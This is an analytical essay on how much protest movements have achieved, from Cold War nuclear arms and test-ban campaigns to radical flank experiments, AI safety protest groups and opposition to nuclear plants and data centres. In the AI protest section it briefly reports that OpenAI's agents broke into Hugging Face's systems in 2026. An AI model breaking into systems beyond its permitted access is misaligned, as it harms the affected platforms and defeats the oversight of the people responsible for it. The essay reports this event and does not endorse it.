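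Stan Riveles, a retired American arms control negotiator, made the same point when replying to Wittner at the Wilson Center event. He said the zero option began as a ploy to win public support for deploying the missiles. In his experience, officials responded to the movement every day, but they also shaped public opinion and had far more freedom than the beleaguered officials in Wittner's book.

Wittner and Riveles agree on what the officials intended but differ on how much it matters. Officials would not have designed such a ploy if the protesters had been irrelevant, and Reagan himself recalled that the offer grew out of the protests in Europe. But for several years the ploy worked. Soviet leaders refused the offer, and the first American missiles arrived before the end of 1983, even though an estimated five million people had demonstrated that autumn. Protest had made deployment politically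 harder for the governments concerned, but they went ahead with it.

Protest's effect on allies is better documented than its effect on American voters. *Beyond two-level games* (Knopf 1993) draws on interviews with 23 US officials about arms control policy in general, and 17 of them brought up the European missiles or European pressure without being asked. Knopf argues that protest led European governments to press the Americans for talks and strengthened particular factions within Reagan's government. In the 1970s, President Carter had already dropped plans to deploy the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill people while sparing buildings, when European governments would not publicly support it.

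Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, eventually agreed to the zero option. Reagan's officials had advertised it for years as proof of their good faith and could not easily withdraw it. His arms control director, Kenneth Adelman, remembered that "we had to take yes for an answer". Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987 and removed the missiles from Europe. The treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a prohibited missile.

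The protesters therefore did contribute, but indirectly. Without them, the Americans might well have proposed a modest ceiling on missiles or delayed the talks, and Gorbachev would have had no offer of zero missiles to accept. But with a different Soviet leader, the same offer could have remained propaganda.

### Gorbachev and Soviet economics

In a rival account, the West won these concessions through military strength. The United States built new weapons, its allies held firm, and the Soviet Union, running out of money, had to settle. Bone describes a version of this as the dominant story of the Cold War's end and says Wittner wrote against it. On this view, the protesters may even have made concessions less likely, because Soviet leaders had little reason to give up missiles already in place in return for the West giving up missiles that protests might stop anyway.

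The timing gives this argument some support. The Soviet government rejected the zero option when the American missiles were only planned and accepted it after they had arrived. If the European movements had stopped the deployment in 1983, the Soviet Union might have kept its SS-20s. Yet Gorbachev's immediate predecessors also faced a weak economy, and the last of them faced the new missiles too, but none of them accepted the offer. Economic trouble gave a Soviet leader a motive to spend less on weapons, but it did not force him to accept these terms.

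Wittner attributes the difference to ideas. Gorbachev's call for "new thinking" echoed a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. His advisers included veterans of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament, and he often met Western activists. He also said he had absorbed the conclusions of physicians', scientists' and antiwar organisations. But Gorbachev had reasons to flatter Western peace groups, whose sympathy was useful to him, so this is weaker evidence than Eisenhower's private complaints. It also points mainly to small networks of scientists and doctors, which can get a government's attention without mass protest.

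Meyer connects the two accounts by arguing that the freeze movement pushed Reagan back to arms control, and that the revival of arms control gave Gorbachev the leverage to continue his reforms. This is plausible, but it depends on several causal steps, and the outcome still seems to have depended most on Gorbachev.

### Closing the Semipalatinsk test site

The Soviet military carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, over forty years. According to Meduza's *Long live the test ban* (2024), all tests after the 1963 treaty took place underground, which spared people nearby the worst of the fallout, though the explosions still released radioactive gases. In February 1989 Olzhas Suleimenov, a Kazakh poet and member of the Supreme Soviet, the country's highest legislature, learned of one such test. Gorbachev's policy of glasnost (openness) had made it possible to discuss military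 matters in public, and Suleimenov founded a movement to end the tests. Its name, Nevada-Semipalatinsk, linked it to protesters at the American test site.

The nuclear policy scholar Togzhan Kassenova writes that people rallied against the tests for two years while the Kazakh government demanded that Moscow end them. The activists also arranged lessons on peace in schools across Kazakhstan, and Bowdoin College's *Nevada-Semipalatinsk* (2023) mentions demonstrations of support in the United States, Japan and West Germany. The last explosion at the site took place in October 1989. According to Vlast's *Kazakhstan marks 36 years since the last nuclear test at the Polygon*, the Supreme Soviet resolved to close the site that November, and the Kazakh legislature passed a similar resolution in May 1990. The site formally closed on 29 August 1991, days after a coup against Gorbachev failed and while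 Moscow's authority was collapsing.

Testing at Semipalatinsk stopped within nine months of the movement's founding, so the influence of protest is easier to see than in the American cases. Nursultan Nazarbayev, the Kazakh leader who signed the closure decree, said the movement had made a huge contribution, according to The Astana Times. Vlast quotes the researcher Kamila Smagulova, who thinks the public story gives Nazarbayev too much credit and the activists too little. But the movement had unusually favourable conditions, because the central government tolerated dissent and Kazakhstan's own government was moving away from Moscow. A Kazakh campaign making the same arguments in 1975 would almost certainly have ended in arrests.

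Wittner overstates what the movement did when he writes that it forced the closure of the Soviet test sites. Russia kept Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic site where the Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990. Closing Semipalatinsk ended the danger that testing posed to the people who lived around it, but it did not disarm any country.

The closure was part of a wider halt to nuclear testing. In 1992 the US Congress suspended American underground tests for nine months and set conditions on any further ones. According to Wittner, the congressman who sponsored the effort had taken part in the Nevada demonstrations and was indebted to peace groups for their political support. President Clinton later extended the moratorium. Activists with an ally in Congress thus helped win much of what the 1950s movement had asked for, although by then the Cold War was over and the weapons laboratories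 had lost much of their case for testing.

### The chance of nuclear war

In all three cases, there is good evidence that protest influenced a decision and that the decision changed what governments tested or deployed. That is enough to show that the danger from fallout decreased, but it is much harder to show that nuclear war became less likely.

Kennedy hoped that the test ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but some of his advisers doubted it, since a country could develop a bomb with underground tests. China exploded its first bomb fourteen months after the signing. The treaty did improve relations between the superpowers, which may have made later agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, easier to reach. The INF Treaty probably helped more directly. It removed Pershing II missiles, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and so gave Soviet commanders more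 time to check a false alarm. Both sides still had long-range missiles that could destroy the same cities.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald connects protest more directly to the avoidance of nuclear war. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), she argues that no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 partly because people came to see such use as illegitimate, not just risky. Antinuclear movements and non-nuclear states treated the bomb as different in kind from other weapons. Leaders at first avoided using it because they feared the reaction, and later increasingly took for granted that it was not an ordinary option. If she is right, protest reduced the risk even in years when it won no treaty.

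Some of Wittner's best evidence comes from officials who cited public opinion as a reason for nuclear restraint. In 1956 Washington's envoy to the UN grumbled in private that nuclear weapons now had such "a bad name" that the United States could hardly use them. The next year Dulles resisted plans for wider use, arguing that world opinion would not accept it. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser during much of the Vietnam War, wrote that the government held back there because of the public reaction it expected at home and abroad, not because it feared Soviet or Chinese retaliation. Vietnam is an important case because deterrence is a poor explanation for restraint against an enemy without nuclear weapons. But these officials mostly describe political damage, so their words support the first stage of Tannenwald's argument better than the second, in which leaders come to share the moral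 objection.

Surveys suggest that the public's objection is weaker than those officials believed, at least in recent years. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory. Most preferred conventional weapons when both would work equally well, but support for a nuclear strike rose as its advantage grew. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described a war in which a nuclear attack on an Iranian city would save the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. A majority approved of the attack even when it would kill two million civilians.

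Survey respondents answering a hypothetical question have not seen pictures of the victims, and they don't have to consider allies, generals and other states' next moves as a president would. Surveys from the 2010s also can't establish what Americans would have accepted in 1968. Mistaken beliefs about public opinion could have restrained Bundy's colleagues as much as accurate ones. Still, the results make it hard to argue that protest left behind a prohibition that most Americans would uphold under pressure. If restraint depends on what leaders think the public will tolerate, it could weaken if they learn from polls that the public would tolerate more than they assumed.

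Even a small reduction in the chance of war would matter more than the reduction in fallout. If a nuclear war would have killed 100 million people, and protest made one less likely by a tenth of a percentage point over the whole Cold War, then protest saved 100,000 lives in expectation, about nine times the American deaths in the 2001 fallout estimate. Historians could not detect an effect of that size, because the Cold War happened only once and could easily have ended without a nuclear war, with or without the protests.

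## Whether radical groups help or hurt moderate ones

Large movements usually contain groups that disagree about tactics. Some opponents of nuclear weapons, for example, lobbied Congress for a freeze, while others demonstrated at the Nevada test site. Gethin and Pons suggested that transgressive protest has more impact than orderly demonstrations, but they compared whole waves of protest, so their study can't show how one group's tactics affect another group's support. This effect matters to people who lobby for AI regulation, because other opponents of AI companies have begun chaining doors shut.

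The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term radical flank effect in 1984 for the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates. He studied donations to American civil rights organisations in the 1960s and found that white groups gave more money to moderate organisations such as the NAACP. According to Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, this contradicted the common belief that radical black organisations had provoked a white backlash.

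### Contrast and contamination

Radical groups can either help or hurt moderate ones. People judge how extreme a group is partly by comparing it with others, so an organisation that asks for a safety law may seem milder once another group has blocked a motorway. If the moderates seem less extreme, more people will identify with them and support them.

Contamination happens when people don't tell radical and moderate groups apart. They hear that "AI activists" committed arson and think worse of everyone the label covers. Radicals can help moderates with one audience while hurting them with another. A legislator who meets moderate lobbyists every month knows they are not the protesters outside, but a voter who sees one headline a year may not.

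### Experiments with invented protest groups

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested the effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about the climate. They kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied how radical the other group was. Support for the moderates rose when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, but radical demands did not have this effect. Feinberg and other colleagues had earlier argued that extreme tactics put people off a movement. Both findings can be true, because a group's tactics can reduce its own support while increasing support for more moderate groups.

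*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) also measured what happens to the radicals. Each participant read one of three invented newspaper articles about a larger and a smaller protest group. In one article both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in the third only the smaller was violent.

In the first study, 485 people in Britain read about a campaign against a university's decision to serve less sustainable food at its events. The violent activists harassed people and injured a security guard. In the second, 455 Americans read about a campaign to ban fracking, in which the violent activists rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. Participants rated their support for each group from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether they would join its protests.

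| Average support | Both peaceful | Only smaller group violent | Both violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: larger group | 3.36 | 4.12 | 2.57 |
| Britain: smaller group | 3.36 | 1.86 | 2.07 |
| US: larger group | 3.56 | 3.83 | 2.65 |
| US: smaller group | 3.54 | 1.91 | 2.70 |

In Britain, a violent neighbour raised support for the peaceful group by 0.76 points (half a standard deviation). In the United States the gain was 0.27 points (0.16 standard deviations), which could easily be due to chance. Americans supported the violent group 0.79 points less (0.54 standard deviations) when its neighbour was peaceful than when both groups were violent. In Britain that difference was small and not statistically significant.

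Dasch and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the American article said the two groups had once been a single movement and had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared past. If so, moderates gain less when people know that the radicals once belonged to the same movement. But the studies also differed in country, issue and type of violence, so this explanation remains a guess.

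An organiser deciding whether to escalate is choosing between a violent second group and a peaceful one. Compared with staying peaceful, violence reduced support for the smaller British group by 1.5 points, about twice as much as it raised support for the moderate group. In the American study, the violent group lost 1.6 points and the moderate group gained 0.3. Although the losses were larger than the gains, escalating could still be worthwhile if the moderates are the ones who negotiate.

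These participants were reacting to a single article about groups they had never heard of. Studies of real violence are less encouraging, although they measure different things. Dasch and colleagues cite findings that violent civil rights protests moved white American voters towards the Republicans, that the Green Party won fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage, and that a riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement. But they also cite evidence that conservatives were more supportive of the Black Lives Matter protesters' main policy goals where nearby protests in 2020 had been a mix of peaceful and violent.

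Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied armed flanks in 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government or win independence. An armed group fighting at the same time had no significant direct effect on whether the campaign succeeded. But campaigns with armed flanks drew fewer participants, and smaller campaigns succeeded less often, so Chenoweth and Schock concluded that armed flanks may do indirect harm. Dasch and colleagues point out that causation could also run the other way, because activists in an unpopular campaign may turn to radical tactics out of desperation.

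### The Just Stop Oil survey

In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and used the polling company YouGov to survey the same people before and after the protests. Of the 1,741 people who answered the first survey, 1,415 answered the second.

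Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise alone is weak evidence that the blockade had an effect, because the COP27 climate summit began the day before the blockade and ran for almost two weeks. Differences between respondents are better evidence. Those whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and to identify with it more (p = 0.004).

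Average awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support. If these figures are taken at face value, the blockade accounts for about 0.02 points (0.21 × 0.09) of the 0.06-point rise in average support, or roughly a third.

Even that third is uncertain, since people who followed the news closely that week would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the climate in general. Social Change Lab replies that general interest in the climate should also have made these people more supportive of climate policies, and it didn't. That is a reasonable defence, but the result it relies on is discouraging for organisers, since greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly less support for climate policies, though not significantly (p = 0.19). There were also weak signs of polarisation, with sceptics becoming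 less supportive of climate policy and sympathisers more so. Friends of the Earth might gain a few supporters from a blockade without getting any closer to the laws it wants.

Social Change Lab also acknowledges that asking about the two organisations one after the other may have sharpened the contrast between them. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) published the study in *Nature Sustainability* as *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. Simpson co-wrote it, so the survey is not fully independent of the earlier experiments.

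### The AI protest groups

PauseAI, founded in 2023, combines its radical demand for a pause with conventional tactics, and it forbids its members to break the law.

Stop AI is radical in both its goal, a permanent international ban on AI development, and its tactics, which include blockading offices. In February 2025 several members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for one of the organisers, Wynd Kaufmyn, but the jury rejected her argument that the blockade was necessary and convicted her on four charges. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes a supporter who compared her to Rosa Parks. Her lawyer said that the judge dismissed one of the charges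 on free-speech grounds and that she would serve seven days of a 14-day sentence, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, began by asking the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if every other major company credibly did the same. By November 2026 it was making a stronger demand, asking the United States and China for a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities.

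Simpson, Willer and Feinberg argue that a radical group makes a moderate one look more moderate through its tactics rather than its demands. If they are right, Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look moderate, but Stop AI's call for a permanent ban will not.

In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, and a Stop AI member fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that they targeted companies, whereas climate hunger strikers have usually targeted governments. Trazzi had found a one-day PauseAI protest too easy to ignore, and thought pressuring a company meant turning up every day and "actually being annoying".

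The marches of 2026 were larger but still small. In February, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, marched past AI companies' offices in London. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. Hundreds marched in London again in late November, according to Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper.

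Attendance at the San Francisco marches has not clearly grown. Trazzi counted nearly 200 people in March. Reports put the July march at about 400 (Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'*, 2026) or just over 200 (Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*). Dozens came in September (Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, 2026). About two dozen came to an October rally outside OpenAI, one of many in a walkout across 50 American cities arranged by a new organisation, Irreplaceable (KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’*, 2026). On 14 November about 150 people marched in San Francisco, with simultaneous rallies in some twenty cities and about 100 people in Paris (La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado*).

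The 1982 nuclear march in New York drew nearly a million people, well over a thousand times as many as any of these. It took place 25 years after SANE was founded, while PauseAI is three years old, so the AI groups may be at an earlier stage. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, offers another explanation, that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

Alarming news seems to recruit people faster than marches do. According to *Pull the plug*, a newspaper report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 per week after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week in September when an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone.

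### Threats and violence

In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI issued statements condemning violence.

A more serious case followed in April 2026. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old Texan of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatening to burn down the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. According to the federal complaint, he was carrying a document about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction" (KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026)). The state charges include two counts of attempted murder. He did not enter a plea at his first hearing, and in July the case was still awaiting a preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*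 (2026)).

PauseAI said that the suspect had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI had flagged one as ambiguous (Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026)). After he wrote in December that it was "time to actually act", a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, and PauseAI removed him from the forum after the attack. The Decoder nevertheless called him a likely PauseAI follower in the headline of *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026). An attack could easily begin to damage a group's reputation this way, even if the group forbids lawbreaking, though the headline doesn't show that readers thought worse of PauseAI.

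### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, predicted this kind of trouble in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. He thinks an organised popular movement for AI safety would probably do more harm than good, even by the standards of people who take the risks seriously.

He claims that arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to mobilise many people. A movement would have to draw on worries about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology in general, which could then come to dominate it. The protests partly support this. Marchers in July complained about rents and job cuts as well as extinction, and some signs in October were about data centres' water use. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's global chief executive, sees this variety as a strength because people with different concerns have all concluded that AI development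 should slow down. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says the climate movement holds together because its factions agree on an overall goal, and she isn't sure AI's critics could agree on one.

Leicht also argues that movements struggle to change their demands, while useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable. Stop the AI Race changed its main demand within eight months, but a group of a few hundred people can do that more easily than a mass movement. The nuclear freeze movement is a better counterexample, because it helped bring about arms talks even though the freeze never became policy. An outdated demand may do little harm if the movement's main contribution is to put the subject on the agenda.

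His next premise has more historical support. People can't see the risk from AI fall as they can see road deaths fall, so supporters can't easily tell whether a policy is working, and politicians can satisfy them with an ineffective one. This happened to some degree with the 1963 test ban.

Leicht's most distinctive argument is that a movement built by wealthy donors could discredit public support that already exists. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and he thinks public opposition carried weight because it looked spontaneous. If donors build a movement, its critics can call all such opposition artificial. Defenders of movement-building answer that votes count no matter who organised them. Leicht replies that politicians care less about a few thousand activists than about the wider public mood they seem to reflect, and planted activists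 are much weaker evidence of it. Critics can already point to Pull the Plug, which has an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry, according to the report that Formosa Deportiva reposted.

Finally, Leicht thinks the radical flank effect would work against AI safety. He accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly separate, but few people know the field well enough to tell its organisations apart, and policy and protest groups may share funders. The evidence is consistent with this worry but does not confirm it. In the one experiment by Dasch and colleagues that gave the two groups a common origin, the moderates' gain was not significant. Social Change Lab itself says the benefit may be greatest in large movements where radicals and moderates are obviously divided. Leicht would prefer narrower organisations with their own constituencies, such as Encode,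 a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

Rogers agrees that violence can taint a whole movement, but she gives more weight to the benefits of disruption. She cites Insulate Britain. Its roadblocks were unpopular, but Social Change Lab credits them with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes. She also thinks technical experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US argues that a pause is already popular with Americans and that his group's job is to turn that popularity into action. He worries about polarisation too, and wants the message to stay bipartisan.

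Organisers can also point out that safety gains won through institutions have been fragile. Advocates working inside institutions helped to get safety requirements into President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act, but President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its law. These setbacks don't show, however, that a movement would have protected those gains.

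Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which he says changed public opinion very quickly. But Parliament took twenty years to ban the trade after the main campaign committee formed in 1787, and about three decades more to abolish slavery. Many AI protesters think they have far less time than that.

Nobody seems to have traced an AI policy decision to these protests so far. Stop the AI Race's website cites an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to a question about a collective pause. He said this in January 2026, two months before the group's first march but after Trazzi had fasted outside DeepMind's offices. Five days after the November marches for a treaty, Trump told a summit in China that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to N+'s *Trump Rechaza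 Regular a la IA*. By then the American and Chinese governments had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, which gave both governments a reason to want one regardless of the protests.

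## Blocking construction: nuclear power plants and AI data centres

Opponents of AI data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, have achieved more than the marchers because they have stopped individual projects. In 2026 New York became the first state to pause new data centres. These campaigns work much as the campaigns against nuclear power did in the 1970s. Campaigners seldom persuade a government to ban the technology outright, so they try to delay each project and raise its costs until its backers give up.

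### How delay stops a project

Opponents can occupy a site, object to the planning application or sue over the permit, and any of these can delay construction. The owner has usually borrowed to build, and must pay interest while the plant earns nothing. If regulators tighten the rules in the meantime, engineers must redesign parts of the plant and builders may have to redo finished work. Eventually the owner, its lenders or the government may decide the plant is no longer worth the money.

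Suppose a power plant costs $5 billion. The owner spends $1 billion at the start of each of five years and borrows all of it, and the lender adds interest to the debt once a year until the plant opens. The owner then has this much debt on opening day:

| | 8% interest | 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | $6.34 billion | $7.12 billion |
| Two-year stop after two years of building | $6.81 billion | $7.96 billion |
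| Two-year wait once the plant is finished | $7.39 billion | $8.93 billion |

A two-year delay therefore adds between $0.5 billion and $1.8 billion. Redoing a tenth of the work would cost another $0.5 billion before interest. A delay before anyone has spent money adds no interest.

Delay mainly threatens plants that nobody has started building, even though it costs more once construction is well under way. An owner who has already spent $4 billion and needs another $1 billion to finish only has to decide whether the plant is worth that last $1 billion, while an owner who has spent nothing can cancel without losing money. Unstarted plants are also vulnerable partly because delay gives the owner time to find out that the plant isn't needed.

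### Wyhl, Calvert Cliffs and Seabrook

In early 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in the West German state of Baden-Württemberg. Police cleared the site, but a few days later several thousand people took it back and held it for most of the year. According to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, the occupation forced the state government to negotiate, and the two sides informally agreed to suspend the work. Meanwhile, a court in Freiburg had withdrawn an order that let building continue despite a legal challenge, because the judges did not believe a pause would cause an electricity shortage. The plant was never built, and it is hard to say whether the occupation or the lawsuit did more to stop it.

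In the United States, one lawsuit probably delayed more reactors than any site occupation. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland argued that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed civilian reactors, was neglecting a new environmental law. In July 1971 a federal appeals court agreed and told the AEC to independently weigh each plant's environmental costs, even if nobody had raised an objection. The AEC largely stopped issuing licences for about a year and a half while it rewrote its procedures. The lawsuit did not stop the Calvert Cliffs plant, which opened in 1975.

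The occupation of Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, is much better known. On 30 April 1977 about 2,000 members of the Clamshell Alliance walked onto the site, and police arrested 1,414 people. Many refused bail and spent up to two weeks in National Guard armouries, which brought the campaign national attention, but construction continued. The longer delays came from a dispute over the cooling system, from trouble raising money after New Hampshire stopped the company charging customers for an unfinished plant, and from Massachusetts' refusal to help plan an evacuation. The owners abandoned the second of the two reactors, and delay drove the lead owner into bankruptcy in 1988. It had once expected to build both reactors for about $1 billion, but the first alone cost more than $6 billion. That reactor began commercial operation in 1990.

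### Why similar movements had different results

Herbert Kitschelt's influential *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) explains why anti-nuclear protest had different results in France, Sweden, West Germany and the United States by how easily outsiders could take part in policymaking and how well each government could carry out its decisions. Sweden's government was open and effective, so opponents worked through parties and a referendum, and parliament promised to close the reactors by 2010 (a promise it later dropped). The French government was closed and effective, and it built its reactors despite protest. The American and West German governments had trouble carrying out their plans because opponents could obstruct them in the courts and through state authorities. This led to a stalemate in both countries, and reactors became slower and more expensive to build.

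Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, objects that scholars kept returning to the same few countries, usually ones with strong movements, and that many of them, including Kitschelt, ignored public opinion. He studied eighteen rich democracies up to the Chernobyl accident of 1986. For each, he worked out what share of the intended reactors the industry had failed to build or keep running. (Kolb worked for a German foundation that funds protest movements, so he was not a neutral observer.)

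| Country | Strength of protest (0–8) | Conflict among politicians (0–3) | Openness of institutions (0–12) | Intended reactors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| West Germany | 8 | 2 | 8 | 34% |
| United States | 7 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| Switzerland | 7 | 2 | 10 | 44% |
| Denmark | 5 | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| Ireland | 5 | 3 | 1 | 100% |
| Netherlands | 3 | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| Sweden | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8% |
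| Japan | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0% |

Conflict among politicians predicted the outcome best, with a rank correlation of 0.63, followed by public hostility to nuclear power (0.57). The strength of protest was a weaker predictor (0.34), and its correlation was not statistically significant. The correlation for openness was only 0.11, but it rose to 0.51 after Kolb excluded the four countries that had no nuclear programme when protest began.

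He explains that jump by applying the reasoning about sunk costs to whole countries. Denmark's government had spent little on nuclear power. When its prime minister learned from polls in 1976 that the public opposed it, he said that reactors would need broad public support, and the plan stalled. Governments that had already spent heavily on nuclear power defended their programmes, and opponents had to obstruct the plants one at a time. Austria is an exception, because in 1978 its voters refused, by 50.5% to 49.5%, to let a finished reactor open.

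Kolb scores West Germany 8 for openness and Sweden 2, while Kitschelt considered Sweden open and West Germany closed. They disagree because Kolb counts federal states and strong courts as ways for opponents to influence policy, while Kitschelt treated them mainly as obstacles to carrying out a decision. On either account, these institutions gave German opponents of nuclear power ways to delay construction.

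France had no atomic energy law, so its courts could usually examine only whether officials had followed the right procedure. Opponents sued over more than fourteen planned nuclear plants between 1975 and 1981, and judges dismissed or rejected nearly every case. German law demanded every precaution that current science allowed, so German judges could rule on safety itself, and in 1977 they suspended work on four plants. But they had rejected such suits until the political parties began to disagree about nuclear power. In the 1977 case over the Brokdorf plant, the court asked how it was supposed to identify the public interest when politicians had not defined it.

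Violence also had different effects in France and Germany. In July 1977 a march of 40,000 to 60,000 people against a French reactor at Malville ended in fighting with the police, and the French movement never fully recovered. A violent confrontation at Brokdorf in late 1976 put nuclear power at the top of the German political agenda. State branches of both governing parties began to adopt anti-nuclear platforms, and the authorities issued no construction licences from July 1977 to July 1982. The German industry still finished nearly all the projects it had begun before the mid-1970s, but it started and completed only three more.

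German lawsuits permanently stopped only one nuclear plant, Mülheim-Kärlich, and otherwise worked by causing delays. Kolb cites a nuclear industry magazine's estimate that German nuclear electricity would have cost 6.1 pfennigs a unit instead of 14.7 without court-ordered stoppages and changes in safety requirements. The industry had a strong incentive to blame its costs on its opponents, so the true effect may be considerably smaller.

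Kolb's percentages don't measure the effect of protest, because he counts a planned reactor as stopped whether the cause was opposition or a fall in demand. They also don't account for differences in scale. Ireland's 100% is one proposed plant, which the state electricity company had already put on hold once because demand was flat.

He also concludes, unlike Giugni, that protesters succeeded by first winning over politicians and the public. His statistics don't support this. Across the eighteen countries, stronger protest was only weakly associated with conflict among politicians (0.20, not significant) and had no relation to public opinion (0.01). The German parties' change of position after Brokdorf is better evidence, but it is one case.

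### The collapse in American orders

American utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and after 1978 they ordered no more for about thirty years. Orders collapsed two years before the occupation at Seabrook and four years before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so neither event could have caused the original fall, although opponents of nuclear power often take credit for the decline and others blame the accident. Either event could have led to later cancellations.

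Slower growth in demand for electricity fits the timing much better. Demand had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it every decade, and utilities had ordered reactors expecting that growth to continue. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand grew less than half as fast. In a 1983 study of cancelled reactors, the US Energy Information Administration found that falling demand forecasts were the most common reason. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which anti-nuclear protesters had not been blocking. Rising interest rates then made every delay more expensive.

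Construction costs were also rising well before Three Mile Island. The energy economist Charles Komanoff found in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the real cost of a unit of nuclear capacity more than doubled between the plants finished in 1971 and those finished in 1978, which he attributed largely to stricter safety requirements. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found steep increases among reactors begun between 1967 and 1972, and very high costs for many of those still under construction at the time of the accident. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers.

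Kolb argues that litigation and protest helped bring about the stricter requirements, so even cancellations for economic reasons were partly political. This seems right, and the Calvert Cliffs ruling is the clearest example, but none of the cost studies isolates how much the opponents contributed. Falling demand would probably have stopped most of the orders even without opposition, but it did not make the outcome inevitable. France went through the same oil crisis and built its reactors, with a state-owned utility that could borrow cheaply and courts that rarely interfered.

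### Germany's phase-out

West Germany's movement also helped to create a political party, the Greens, which entered the national government in 1998. In June 2000 that government agreed with the utilities to limit how much more electricity each reactor could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. A 2002 law put the agreement into effect and banned new plants. Kolb calls this route, in which a movement gains influence by entering government, the political access mechanism.

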